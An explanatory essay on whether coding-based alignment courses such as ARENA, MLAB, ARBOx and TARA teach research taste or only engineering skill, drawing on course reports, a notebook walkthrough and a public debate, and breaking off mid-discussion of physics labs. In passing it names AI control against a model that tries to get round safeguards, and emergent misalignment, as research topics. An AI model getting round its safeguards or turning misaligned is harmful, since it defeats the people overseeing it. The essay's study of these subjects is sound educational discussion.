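# Do coding-based AI alignment courses teach research taste or only engineering fluency?

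## What are coding-based alignment courses, and what is research taste?

Coding-based alignment courses are intensive programmes that prepare people for research on AI alignment by having them write code. Participants build small neural networks, study the internals of language models and train game-playing agents, usually in pairs. Most of the work is in exercise notebooks, which contain explanations, unfinished code for the learner to complete, and tests to check the answers. The courses last between two weeks and about three months and tend to end with a capstone, a short project of the participant's own. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator in London, is the best known. People who have taken or taught these courses disagree about whether they help to build research taste, meaning the judgement that guides open-ended research decisions, or teach little beyond skill with the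 tools.

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to keep them under human control as they grow more capable. Some researchers study the internal computations of neural networks, which is known as mechanistic interpretability. Others write evaluations, which are tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies, or work on AI control, which looks for safeguards that would hold even if a model tried to get round them. No authority ranks these approaches, and experiments seldom settle which matters most, because researchers disagree about how an advanced system would go wrong and much of the worry concerns systems stronger than any they can yet study. *ARENA 2.0*, O'Rourke and McDougall's account of the course's second cohort, says one goal was for participants to form their own views of the rival research agendas. O'Rourke and McDougall found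 success hard to measure because "there isn't really a 'correct' belief here". Newcomers to the field have no agreed list of problems to work through, so choosing a problem is part of the research.

### From MLAB to ARENA and its offshoots

The first of these courses was MLAB, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp. Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure, two nonprofits in Berkeley, California, announced its first run for January 2022. They wanted to bring people interested in alignment up to date with modern machine-learning engineering. They planned for about 20 places, but 28 people took part. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the coding school App Academy. A second MLAB followed that summer. Redwood Research's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* lists its dates as 15 August to 2 September.

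MLAB expected applicants to be strong programmers with about a year of university mathematics. Participants worked in pairs for about eight hours a day, implementing many small things in a planned order. Shlegeris preferred this to reading papers or reproducing whole papers because participants would learn much sooner whether a decision was a good one. Later courses shared this preference and reused much of the material. Redwood Research hired three participants and three teaching assistants from the first cohort, but after the second cohort it had no plans for a third.

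The other ancestor is a deep learning curriculum that the researcher Jacob Hilton put online for self-study. It consists of papers and exercises on topics relevant to aligning large language models, and it has no cohort, timetable or standard solutions. Hilton expected most newcomers to find it hard, especially without a mentor.

ARENA's second cohort, in 2023, spent six weeks on a curriculum that O'Rourke and McDougall traced to Hilton's list, MLAB and lessons from a first run. They wanted participants to gain technical skill, progress towards a career in alignment, and form their own views of the research agendas. By 2026 ARENA had a five-week format with an optional first week, and it scheduled three cohorts for the year, beginning with ARENA 7.0 in January. The course covers the basics of neural networks, then transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) and interpretability,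 then reinforcement learning, then evaluations, and ends with a week-long capstone project.

ARENA's eighth cohort ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026. It drew 571 applications, up from about 370 for the previous cohort, and 26 people finished. Twelve of them had doctorates or were working towards them, and eight had already worked or done research in AI safety, so it is not really a course for beginners. The organisers had widened the syllabus beyond interpretability, adding a chapter on alignment science and material on AI control. The ninth and most recent cohort had about 30 places and was scheduled for 5 October to 6 November.

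ARENA's goals have also changed. It now aims to find strong participants, teach them machine-learning skills for safety work, connect them with people in the field and speed up their move into it. In 2023, one goal was for participants to form a view of the rival research agendas, which was the goal closest to the choice of problems. This is no longer a listed goal, but ARENA hopes it will happen in the London office the course shares with other safety organisations, where participants can talk about research agendas with the people who pursue them.

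Several groups have adapted the material for people who cannot spend five weeks in London. In *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)*, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub offered an early two-week version of MLAB to people with no experience of machine learning. CaMLAB inspired ARBOx, a two-week course in Oxford that condenses the ARENA syllabus. The student-oriented Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) launched ARBOx in January 2025 and ran its fourth edition in the summer of 2026. According to OAISI's *Apply for ARBOx4* (2026), the organisers considered adding a "generalist" stream on subjects such as evaluating projects and grants, strategy, and deciding which new projects to start, but kept only the technical stream for that edition.

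TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, spreads the ARENA notebooks over 14 Saturdays so that people with jobs can attend. Its organisers tried it in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025 with 21 participants, 19 of whom finished. Each day of ARENA took a week in TARA. The whole curriculum would have taken 25 weeks at that pace, so the organisers left out reinforcement learning and used the last three weeks for projects. TARA accepted about 75 people in six cities for its first round of 2026, and *Zac Broeren's Quick takes* lists twelve target cities for the second, from Auckland to Delhi.

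Tutke, the Finnish Center for Safe AI, and Effective Altruism Finland ran the Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp in the summer of 2025. Its two organisers had a month to prepare and very little money. They taught the ARENA notebooks online for five weeks and saved the budget for a sixth week in person in Finland, because they thought closed exercises suited remote study and open-ended projects were too valuable to leave out. Each chapter was followed by a day of revision and discussion, with short readings on the strategy of safety research.

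| Course | Organiser | Length | Size | Stated aim | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLAB | Redwood Research | 3 weeks, full-time | 28 people, then about 40 places | Machine-learning skills relevant to alignment research | Last ran in 2022 |
| Deep learning curriculum | Jacob Hilton | Self-paced | No cohorts | Deep learning topics relevant to aligning language models | A source for ARENA's curriculum |
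| ARENA | ARENA | 5 weeks, full-time, first week optional | About 30 places | Engineering skills, community and confidence to contribute to technical AI safety | Ninth cohort scheduled for October and November 2026 |
| ARBOx | OAISI | 2 weeks, full-time | At least 19 in the second edition | Building skills in AI safety rapidly | Fourth edition scheduled for June and July 2026 |
| TARA | TARA | 14 weeks, part-time | 21 in the pilot, about 75 in early 2026 | A faster path to technical safety research | Second round of 2026 recruited in July and August |
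| Finnish bootcamp | Tutke | 6 weeks, full-time or part-time | 12 people | Preparing participants to produce or support safety work | Ran in summer 2025 |

### Courses and mentorship programmes

Courses set exercises with known answers, while mentorship programmes set research projects whose results nobody knows in advance. MATS, the largest mentorship programme discussed here, gives its fellows a stipend, a computing budget and ten weeks of research under a mentor from an organisation such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Redwood. At LASR Labs in London, teams of three or four spend 13 weeks writing a technical paper with an experienced supervisor. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, written by a MATS research manager who had been a participant and teaching assistant at ARENA, puts ARENA's output at about 75 people a year, compared with more than 200 for MATS.

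TARA's organisers place their course between introductory reading courses, which explain the risks of AI but give little practice, and selective fellowships, which expect technical skill on arrival. Broeren reported that nine of the 15 people TARA tracked from its 2025 pilot had a fellowship or a job in AI safety within a year. The sample was small and there was no comparison group, so it is unclear how many would have got there without the course. Not everyone follows this order, since some people have already done safety research when they start ARENA.

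The capstone project is the part of a course closest to research, but even there participants' freedom to choose what to work on has limits. ARENA encourages participants to reproduce the results of a published paper related to the syllabus, though it will support other well-scoped projects. TARA let its first cohort choose from a wide field, and its organisers later considered offering ready-scoped proposals next time to raise the quality of the results. That might well produce better projects, but it would also give participants less practice in choosing and scoping their own. A mentorship programme can have the same effect, because a fellow who joins a mentor's existing line of work may never have to decide which line of work is worth pursuing.

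### Engineering fluency and two meanings of taste

Engineering fluency is the ability to write, run and debug machine-learning experiments quickly with standard tools, such as PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, and TransformerLens, a library for inspecting the internals of language models. A fluent engineer can take a method from a published paper, get it running on a different model, and find the fault when the results look wrong. Many of the questions in ARENA's surveys are about how confident participants are at tasks like these, such as building a small transformer from scratch. Even a very fluent engineer can choose experiments that aren't worth running.

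Research taste is harder to define, and two well-known interpretability researchers use the term differently. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Chris Olah uses it to mean roughly the ability to choose good problems. He thought this ability was hard to develop because testing an idea properly often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few results a year to learn from.

Neel Nanda, whose open-source teaching material ARENA has drawn on, uses the term much more broadly, to mean the intuitions and judgement that guide a researcher's decisions when there is no obvious right answer. These decisions include choosing a problem, but also judging whether an odd result is worth following up, whether a planned experiment will distinguish between two explanations, and which claim from a set of messy findings deserves a reader's attention. Nanda defines taste this broadly because he regards good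 judgement as a fairly general skill, so getting better at one kind of decision often helps with the others.

That last point is a claim about how people learn. If Nanda is right, a course that helps someone choose better experiments should also help them choose better problems, but if the two abilities develop separately, it could help only with experiments.

ARENA teaches a method from a study of how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "When Anna and Tom went out, Tom gave the keys to". The researchers traced the model's ability to answer "Anna" correctly to a circuit, a group of components in the network that work together. ARENA suggests applying the method to other circuits as a possible capstone, so an imaginary participant decides to spend capstone week finding out how the same model closes brackets. On the second day, she switches off a component that had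 looked essential, and the model does almost as well without it. She suspects that another component is taking over and designs an experiment to distinguish this from a measurement error. She drops an unproductive side question, and on Friday she presents one modest finding that she can defend.

By Nanda's definition, she showed good taste several times that week. By Olah's, her taste depends only on whether bracket-closing in a small, old model was a good problem, and she chose it because the method was available and the course had suggested something similar. If the finding doesn't change anyone's mind about how to make AI systems safe, the course has taught her much of what Nanda means by taste but nothing of what Olah means.

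Tactical taste is judgement within a project, such as which experiment to run next or which anomaly to follow. Strategic taste, also called problem selection, is judgement about which problems and directions deserve months of work. Olah's definition covers only strategic taste, while Nanda's covers both. Nanda reckons that a researcher often learns within minutes or days whether a tactical decision was sound, but may wait months or years to find out about a strategic one. A five-week course therefore has time for many tactical decisions and their results, but it will usually end before anyone can tell whether a participant chose a good problem, unless the organisers accept a quicker substitute such as an experienced researcher's opinion of the idea.

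Critics argue that the courses' small exercises, with one right answer and ready-made tests, remove the uncertainty and decisions involved in real research. The MATS research manager made this argument in *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*. Another worry is streetlighting, where graduates choose problems because their new tools make progress easy, whether or not those problems matter most.

Defenders of the courses reply that people develop judgement by running experiments. Olah also warned in *Research Taste Exercises* against searching for the perfect problem before starting hands-on work. James Hindmarch of ARENA and a member of ARBOx's staff both welcomed the critic's proposal for week-long research sprints on small, open-ended projects, but wanted the sprints to supplement the courses rather than replace them.

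## What does a participant practise, and what do the courses report?

Participants at ARENA spend most of their first four weeks on exercise notebooks. The notebook on the GPT-2 small circuit is worth examining closely because the study behind it is public, so readers can compare the researchers' work with the learner's. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) calls the model's task indirect object identification and gives the example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". All five researchers worked at Redwood Research, including Buck Shlegeris of MLAB.

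The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object of the sentence. A simple rule for finding it is to list the names so far (Mary, John, John), cross out any name that appears twice, and give the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found that the circuit roughly follows this rule, with different components handling each step.

### One notebook, step by step

Callum McDougall, who founded ARENA, wrote the exercises. He started from TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook by Neel Nanda that attempts the same analysis with ready-made code. McDougall then reproduced more of the results directly from the paper and divided his working notebook into exercises.

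GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which move information from earlier words in the text to later ones. Each head adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. At the end, the model turns this total into a score, or logit, for every possible next word, with higher logits for more probable words.

The learner begins by loading the model and some pairs of prompts. Each pair contains an ordinary sentence and a corrupted version with the names swapped, which changes the correct answer. She then writes a function to calculate the logit difference, the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's. *The IOI circuit & activation patching*, an unsigned study guide to the notebook, gives an example in which "Mary" has a logit of 3.2 and "John" 1.7, so the difference is 1.5. Probabilities grow exponentially with logits, so the model gives "Mary" about 4.5 times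 the probability of "John". Across 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

The function is a few lines long, but it has to pick the right two numbers for each prompt from a large table of logits. A supplied test checks the output, so the learner finds out within seconds whether she has made a mistake.

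The next stage is logit attribution. Since the residual stream is a sum, the learner can split the final logit difference into a contribution from each head, apart from a rescaling step just before the end. Each head's contribution is *h* · (*u*(Mary) − *u*(John)), where *h* is the head's output and *u*(name) is the direction in the residual stream that raises that name's logit. The learner writes code for this calculation and plots the result for every head. Most of the direct contribution comes from a few heads in the last layers, but the plot doesn't show which earlier heads supplied them with information.

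To find those, she needs to change the model's internal values as it runs. In activation patching, she runs the model on one sentence of a pair and replaces one internal value with the value recorded when it ran on the other. If the logit difference changes a lot, that value carried information the model was using. Repeating this for every layer and every position in the sentence produces a heat map of where the important information is.

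With activation patching, the learner can't tell whether a head affected the answer directly, because changing one head also changes every later head that depends on it. Wang and colleagues invented path patching to deal with this. They recorded a head's output on a version of the sentence with three unrelated names. Then they ran the model again on the original sentence, substituted the recorded output along only one chosen path, and measured how far the logit difference fell.

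McDougall found many variants of path patching, some of them complicated, so the learner first writes the simplest one, which patches from a head directly to the final value of the residual stream. Correct code reproduces one of the paper's main results, that patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (9.6 is layer 9, head 6) greatly reduces the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 greatly increases it.

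Wang and colleagues called the three helpful heads name movers because they draw on the correct name and copy it to the output. To check this, they simulated what each head would write if it drew only on a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Another round of path patching finds the heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Heads earlier in the model detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, and the notebook's final stage reproduces the paper's check that each head is needed.

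McDougall tried to make each exercise test one idea at a time. Functions come with notes on their inputs and expected outputs, and sections begin with a short list of learning objectives and end, where possible, with a satisfying plot or piece of model output. When he got stuck during his own replication, he usually turned the solution into a hint. This is good teaching, but it also means that learners already have help when they reach the hard parts of the investigation.

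### Which decisions the learner inherits

Wang and colleagues had to make several decisions before writing any of this code, and more as their results came in. The table compares these decisions with those left to someone doing the core exercises.

| Decision | What Wang and colleagues chose | What remains for the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Indirect object identification, because it is meaningful in ordinary language and a simple rule can solve it | Nothing |
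| Model | GPT-2 small, a real language model rather than a toy one | Nothing |
| Prompts | 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, plus a comparison set with three unrelated names | Loading and inspecting them |
| Measure | Logit difference, with the probability of the correct name as a second measure | Writing the function |
| Method | Tracing the circuit backwards from the output by path patching | Writing and debugging the code |
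| Rival explanations | Separate experiments to test what each type of head does | Running the chosen experiments and interpreting the plots |
| When to stop | After three numerical checks, the hardest of which the circuit failed | Nothing: the exercises come to an end |

The comparison set, a small item in the table, nearly misled Wang and colleagues. To test whether a head mattered, they replaced its output with an average, taken at first over many ordinary sentences from the task. Those sentences all repeat a name, so the average still contained the information that a name had occurred twice. Replacing the output of the heads that detect repetition therefore seemed to make little difference, and a less careful team might have concluded that those heads didn't matter. The researchers then switched to sentences with three unrelated names. Noticing this kind of problem is a good example of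 tactical taste, but the learner gets the corrected comparison set from the start, so she never sees the misleading result that would have shown her why the choice matters.

Redundancy in the model caused another difficulty. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers, other heads took over their function. Someone who expected important components to be irreplaceable could have dismissed the name movers as unimportant. The researchers investigated and named the substitutes backup name movers. A learner who has read about backup heads will know how to interpret the same result, but she hasn't had to think of the explanation herself.

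They also had to decide when the explanation was good enough to publish. They had focused on attention heads and left the model's other main components, the MLP layers, for future work, even though the model can't do the task if all the MLP layers after the first are knocked out. They could only speculate about why some heads push against the correct answer. Stopping there was reasonable, but other researchers might have continued for months or given up earlier.

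A course could not leave all of this open in a week that also covers building a transformer. The exercises still require some judgement, since the learner has to decide whether a strange heat map is a discovery or a bug, and what to check first. But she is working within an investigation that somebody else designed, and she knows that a correct answer exists. Somebody else has also already decided which behaviour to study and whether it is worth months of work, which are the two decisions that belong to strategic taste.

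### The syllabus and the capstone week

The other weeks follow a similar pattern. A typical day starts with a morning lecture and perhaps a short reading, and then participants work through the exercises in pairs. They can call over a teaching assistant through Slack when they get stuck. According to ARENA's call for applicants, some weeks become more open-ended after the core exercises.

The optional opening week covers the basics of neural networks: PyTorch, backpropagation, the optimisation methods that adjust a network's weights during training, and networks for processing images. The following week, participants build and train a transformer, then move on to interpretability. Those who finish the core exercises can choose a topic from a large set of further exercises, on subjects such as model editing and circuit discovery. In the summer of 2026, some participants reported that they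 and others had only got about halfway through the week's intended material, so not everyone will have had time to choose.

The reinforcement learning week covers training models by reward. Participants implement two standard algorithms, DQN and PPO, and use them to train game-playing agents. They then apply PPO to a language model, with rewards based on human preferences. Developers use this method, known as RLHF, to make chatbots more helpful and less harmful.

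In the evaluations week, participants work out how a model might cause harm, write a multiple-choice test for a relevant ability or tendency, and run it with Inspect, a software library from the UK's AI Security Institute. They also build agents, which are language models that can use tools and act over several steps. This week seems to leave more to the participant than the circuit notebook does, because designing a test means deciding what to measure and what would count as evidence. ARENA reports that participants in its eighth cohort often found the exercises less polished than those of earlier weeks and said they got less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track. Some wanted clearer guidance on what makes an evaluation strong or weak. Unfinished teaching material probably explains some of these complaints, but open-ended work also tends to feel this way, because no test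 can show whether a designer has measured the right thing.

The course ends with the capstone. After the fourth cohort, in autumn 2024, ARENA described the capstone's purpose as consolidating what participants had learned, exploring an area of safety in more depth and giving them a taste of real research. Teaching assistants supervise the projects, and participants' freedom lies mostly in choosing a paper to reproduce and deciding how far to extend it. Since the fifth cohort, the capstone week has also included careers talks and conversations with former participants, leaving fewer than five full days for research. Several participants in each of the last three cohorts for which ARENA has published results wanted more time for projects. The eighth cohort also had a hackathon, which gave participants another chance to run a small project from start to finish.

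The syllabus has changed considerably over the years. In 2023, the second cohort studied ARENA material on training at scale, which is no longer one of the main topics, and the evaluations week only arrived in 2024. The largest expansion came in 2026, between the seventh and eighth cohorts, when McDougall wrote a chapter on alignment science with five new sets of exercises:

- emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated situations;
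- the science of misalignment, which is about finding out why a model misbehaved;
- interpreting reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer;
- "LLM psychology" and thought anchors, the steps in a model's written reasoning that have the most influence on its answer;
- investigator agents, which are AI systems that probe another model to find out how it behaves.

Each set should take one or two days. ARENA's staff also added interpretability material, including linear probes (simple classifiers that detect a property in a model's internal activations). Other additions covered AI control, case studies in evaluations, and reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. The eighth cohort liked the alignment science and control material, but found some of the alignment science sets took longer than a day.

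These additions bring the course closer to current research, but a newer topic doesn't necessarily leave more decisions to the learner. In an exercise on investigator agents, for example, she might have to decide which behaviour to look for and how to recognise it, or the notebook might supply both and leave her to write only the code that connects the two models. ARENA's reports on the new chapter list its topics and the expected time, but not which decisions the learner makes. If McDougall used his earlier method, he will have carried out the investigation first and then broken it into exercises with known solutions. But researchers still disagree about why models misbehave, so a notebook on that subject could easily include questions without a settled answer. There isn't enough evidence to conclude that the new notebooks are more open-ended than the old ones.

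### What participants report

ARENA asks participants to rate their own skills before the first day and again on the last day. It surveyed all 29 people in its seventh cohort, which ran from 5 January to 6 February 2026. On a scale from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert), their average self-rating rose from 3.7 to 7.0 in interpretability, from 4.0 to 7.0 in reinforcement learning and from 4.5 to 7.9 in evaluations. They gave the course 9.7 out of 10 for enjoyment and 9.1 for leaving them in a stronger position to work in technical AI safety.

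Participants finished even more confident about the specific tasks they had practised than about each subject as a whole. Their confidence in identifying circuits, which the notebook described above covers, rose from 4.2 to 8.7. Confidence in designing an evaluation rose from 6.4 to 9.3, and in building a DQN agent from 6.1 to 9.3. This would be expected if they had learned to do certain things well and also discovered how much else there is to know.

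ARENA's two 2025 cohorts, in spring and autumn, gave similar answers. The table shows participants' average self-ratings out of 10 before and after the course, and their estimates of how long the taught material would have taken them to learn alone.

| Cohort | Participants | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Evaluations | Estimated self-study time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 5.0, spring 2025 | 28 | 3.4 to 6.1 | 3.2 to 6.4 | 3.9 to 7.5 | 9.3 weeks |
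| ARENA 6.0, autumn 2025 | 27 | 3.7 to 6.1 | 3.2 to 5.8 | 4.2 to 7.0 | 10.8 weeks |
| ARENA 7.0, early 2026 | 29 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 4.0 to 7.0 | 4.5 to 7.9 | 9.4 weeks |
| ARENA 8.0, summer 2026 | 26 | 3.7 to 6.4 | 3.0 to 6.0 | 3.7 to 7.3 | 9.6 weeks |

The gains are all between 2.4 and 3.6 points. The sixth cohort's figures are slightly uncertain, because ARENA also gives lower starting averages for interpretability (3.4) and evaluations (3.9). The fourth cohort isn't in the table because its 33 participants rated their skills only at the end, and out of 7. Their average ratings were 5.64 for interpretability tasks, 5.44 for reinforcement learning and 6.0 for evaluations. They estimated that learning the material alone would have taken them 10.2 weeks on average.

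The seventh cohort had the highest final scores, but it also started with the highest ratings in reinforcement learning and evaluations. The eighth started lower in both and gained just as much. ARENA attributes its lower ratings to the many doctoral researchers from other fields in the cohort, who were very aware of what they didn't know about AI safety. The eighth cohort's lower final scores therefore don't show that the expanded syllabus taught people less.

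ARENA also asked the seventh cohort to name the most valuable thing they had gained. Staff sorted the free-text answers into themes, counting some answers under more than one. Of 46 mentions, 14 were of machine-learning skills and knowledge, 12 of personal connections in the field, 12 of confidence to take on technical safety work, six of better career prospects and two of the capstone project. In the eighth cohort, skills had 18 of 39 mentions, connections 12, confidence five, and career prospects and direction four. None of the themes for either cohort was about judging which research problems matter.

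### How much self-ratings can show

The surveys are good evidence that participants felt more capable by the end, and some of that feeling must be justified. Someone who has written a working PPO agent and passed the tests has learned something about reinforcement learning, even if an average rise of three points doesn't measure exactly how much. Organisers can also use the surveys to see which weeks are too rushed or need better exercises.

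A participant's standards change along with her skills, which makes her ratings before and after the course hard to compare. Suppose she rates herself 5 for interpretability before the course, learns enough to realise that 2 would have been more accurate, and rates herself 7 at the end. Her ratings show a gain of two points when the real gain was five. Some members of the sixth cohort thought this had happened to them, so ARENA asked the seventh cohort how accurate their first ratings had been. Roughly equal numbers said too high, too low and about right. Most of the eighth cohort thought their first ratings had been broadly accurate, but a significant minority thought they had underrated themselves, which would make the measured gain too large. These answers are also self-assessments, but they don't show a consistent error in one direction.

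Participants also fill in the final survey on the last day, after weeks of hard work with people they have come to like, so many will want to believe the time was well spent. Ratings from that day can't show how much participants will remember six months later, or whether they could use the skill without a teaching assistant.

The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. ARENA selects motivated people who can already program, and many of them would have kept learning if the course had turned them down. The self-study estimate is meant to allow for this. The seventh cohort's 9.4 weeks is the sum of four averages: 1.6 weeks for the fundamentals, 3.2 for interpretability, 3.0 for reinforcement learning and 1.6 for evaluations. The course teaches the same material in four weeks. If the estimates are right, someone studying alone at a steady pace would have covered a little over 40% of it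 in that time, so the course would account for somewhat more than half of what participants learned.

But the estimates are guesses about something the participants didn't do. They could be too high, because the material seems harder in retrospect, or too low, because people underestimate how often they would give up. One member of the eighth cohort said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to study the material at all, rather than speed. Without ARENA, someone like that might have done no study instead of nine weeks of it.

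Six of the 26 people in ARENA's eighth cohort finished the five-week course with confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, but all six had received their offers before it began. The course therefore didn't get them hired, though it may well have helped them do their new jobs better. Job counts like this can be misleading without a comparison. Another six participants were applying for jobs, and ARENA attributed two of those applications directly to the participants' time there.

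Even with good controls, these surveys would mainly test engineering fluency. The questions cover confidence in technical subjects and tasks, satisfaction with the course, and career plans. ARENA's published results include no measure of problem choice, such as participants' rankings of possible projects or experienced researchers' ratings of the problems they chose for their capstones. The closest measure is a question about careers. In the eighth cohort, 18 of the 26 people said their goals had shifted at least partly during the course, and four called the change significant. Some may have changed their minds about which problems matter, while others may have discovered which kind of work they enjoy or where the jobs are.

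Participants may learn about problem choice outside the exercises. One participant in the eighth cohort valued conversations with others for finding out "what people seem to think is important", and thought this would help them learn independently afterwards. Knowing what other researchers consider important is a useful start, but a person with good strategic taste can also tell when those researchers are wrong. A participant who spent capstone week on a trivial problem could give the same answers to every skills question in the survey as one who spent it on an important problem.

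## Does practice on set exercises carry over to open-ended research?

People who trace a known circuit in GPT-2 small during ARENA's interpretability week hope the practice will later help them with questions nobody has answered yet. Psychologists use the term "transfer" for applying a skill learned on one kind of task to a different kind. If the skills don't transfer, a participant could do very well at ARENA and be no better at research afterwards. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* prompted a long public discussion of this problem, with organisers and former participants replying in the comments.

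### The case for research sprints

Lovkush Agarwal, a research manager at MATS, wrote the proposal. The MATS staff profile *Lovkush Agarwal* lists a doctorate in pure mathematics, jobs as a lecturer and data scientist, and then several AI safety programmes in 2024 and 2025. Agarwal had taught at ARBOx as well as ARENA, and could now see at MATS what full-time research demanded.

Agarwal argued that the notebooks train skills that few new researchers lack. A safety researcher has to direct her own coding, design experiments, set up computing infrastructure and exercise taste. ARENA's exercises, with their ready-made tests, give little practice in most of this. Agarwal thought the notebooks also left out a good deal of ordinary machine learning. Participants mostly use the hyperparameters they are given (settings, such as the learning rate, that control how a network trains) and have no time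 to learn how to tune them or recognize when they are causing a problem. The notebooks also give little practice in collecting and cleaning data or choosing hardware. If Agarwal is right, the course has gaps in engineering fluency as well as in taste.

The alternative was a preparatory week followed by four research sprints, each lasting a week.

| Week | Theme | What participants would do |
|---|---|---|
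| Zero (optional) | Research engineering and working habits | Learn to use coding agents, estimate computing needs and run code safely; practise project management, collaboration and explaining how a project would reduce risk |
| One | Mechanistic interpretability | A small research project |
| Two | Evaluations | A small research project |
| Three | Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | A project on model organisms, which are models trained to have a particular fault so that researchers can study it |
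| Four | Free choice or software engineering | Explore a topic of their own in depth, or contribute to open-source packages |

Applicants would have to pass an automated test showing that they already knew the notebooks. Fellows from MATS or similar programmes would mentor each project for a week, which would give them some low-risk mentoring practice. Agarwal expected many projects to fail and didn't mind, since research often fails and the aim was to learn. The plan followed Neel Nanda's advice to study the basics of interpretability and then move on to small projects.

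Participants in these sprints would make far more tactical decisions than they do in a notebook. They might not get much more practice at choosing problems, though, because somebody else would pick the problem in most weeks. One benefit Agarwal expected was that mentors would set more relevant research directions. A commenter who doubted the plan predicted that organisers would have to prepare specific projects of 20 to 30 hours with concrete goals so that participants wouldn't feel lost.

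### Replies from an alumnus and the organisers

The commenter sturb, who had completed both ARENA and MATS, supported the proposal. They had enjoyed ARENA and thought its materials were very good, but wrote that the mental training from its exercises "has not transferred into doing better research for me to a significant extent". They thought most of the valuable content, chiefly the material on how transformers work and parts of the interpretability section, would fit into a week. They most valued the confidence to pursue research, the validation of getting in, the friendships, and contact with the people working in ARENA's London office.

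This account is useful because someone who has been through MATS knows what months of research are like. But it is only one person's account, and people don't always notice when earlier practice helps them. A researcher who finds a bug in ten minutes may not remember that a notebook taught her where to look. The commenter also pointed out that many excellent interpretability researchers never did anything like the notebooks, so the notebooks aren't necessary. But someone who learned the same things elsewhere might have learned them faster at ARENA.

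James Hindmarch of ARENA conceded that four weeks of sprints would probably be more effective than four weeks of exercises for people who already knew the ARENA material. But he thought few such people would apply, since most people struggle to get through the notebooks alone. Another commenter calculated that someone who did one notebook a fortnight would need most of a year to qualify. Hindmarch also objected to converting ARENA because he thought the field already had many programmes offering research and relatively few teaching skills. He expected newcomers to need at least as much help from teaching assistants with sprints as with the exercises.

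Agarwal replied that nobody has to finish every notebook. As a participant, Agarwal had worked through only two of the five large interpretability notebooks offered at the end of that week, and later taught the others after skimming their opening sections. The two also disagreed about who takes the course. Hindmarch was thinking of people at an early stage, while Agarwal regarded most ARENA participants as halfway to a research job and ready for a sprint without more exercises.

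James Lester, the president of OAISI, had worked on admissions and evaluation for ARBOx's second and third editions. He was keen on the sprints as a next step after a course. He thought much of ARBOx's value came from confidence, motivation and a sense of direction, which are hard to get from studying the same notebooks alone. This could explain why a two-week course had such a good record of placing people, since confidence may not take five weeks to build. Of the 19 people who answered the second edition's survey, 14 were happy with the course's length and the other five wanted it longer.

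Hindmarch and Lester mostly defended the courses on grounds other than transfer. Someone who leaves ARENA with more confidence and a clearer direction may well do research she would otherwise never have tried. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't mean practicing path patching made her a better judge of experiments.

### Signalling, selection and transfer

Agarwal also claimed that the course's biggest benefit to the field was as a signal to other programmes. A course works as a signal when listing it on an application persuades selectors that the applicant is good, whether or not the course improved her. Agarwal's evidence was that many participants had done safety research before they arrived, and that at least four people from ARBOx had gone on to competitive fellowships: one at Anthropic, two at LASR Labs and one at MATS.

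Hindmarch considered this evidence weak, because people who do well after a two-week course might have learned a lot from it. Lester added that ARBOx participants rated it 9.15 out of 10 on average for developing their technical skills, much higher than for anything to do with signalling. He said those with research experience seemed to find it just as useful as the others. He acknowledged that ratings on the last day can mislead, and said a six-month follow-up was under way.

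Agarwal then wondered whether "signalling" was the right word. The four fellows would probably have had a good chance without ARBOx, because the courses and the fellowships look for the same qualities in applicants. This is selection rather than signalling. If ARENA were mainly a signal, its graduates would do worse if they left it off their applications, whereas if selection explained their success, they would do equally well without mentioning it, or without attending.

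Some of ARENA's participants clearly don't need the course as a signal on applications. ARENA reported that most of the eight people who finished the fifth cohort with job or doctoral offers had them before the course began, as did the six in the eighth cohort. Another commenter similarly argued that, for people who take ARENA after MATS, adding it to an application would impress hardly anyone.

The most relevant evidence is an unpublished comparison that Hindmarch mentioned. ARENA looked at applicants near the borderline for admission and found that attending affected what they did next. Applicants who just get in should closely resemble those who just miss out, so selection can't explain much of the difference. But Hindmarch admitted that the effect could come from signalling. A fellowship might prefer an ARENA graduate because she does better research or because it recognises the name.

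To test for signalling, a programme could ask its selectors to rate identical applications with and without ARENA listed. Any difference in the ratings would be due to the name. Testing for transfer would require judging people's research. Borderline applicants who did and didn't attend could work on the same open-ended problem some months later, and researchers who didn't know who had attended could assess the results. Both tests could come out positive, since a course can impress selectors and also teach something that transfers. Neither side in the discussion had evidence of this kind, so it makes sense to look at a subject where researchers have studied set exercises for longer.

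### What university physics labs teach

Physics departments have debated set exercises for more than a century. In the late nineteenth century, some used laboratories to let students discover phenomena for themselves. As classes grew and curricula became stricter, the experiments became more structured, and many students now follow step-by-step instructions towards a known result in what critics call "cookbook" labs.

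Holmes, Olsen and colleagues (2017), in *Value added or misattributed?*, tested whether labs of this general kind helped students learn the physics they were meant to reinforce. They used nine introductory courses at three American universities, in all of which the lab was optional. The students who chose to take it tended to be stronger, which is the same problem that makes ARENA's results hard to interpret. The researchers got round it by dividing each exam into questions that a lab had covered and questions that no lab had covered. For each student they calculated

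difference score = score on lab-related questions − score on other questions.

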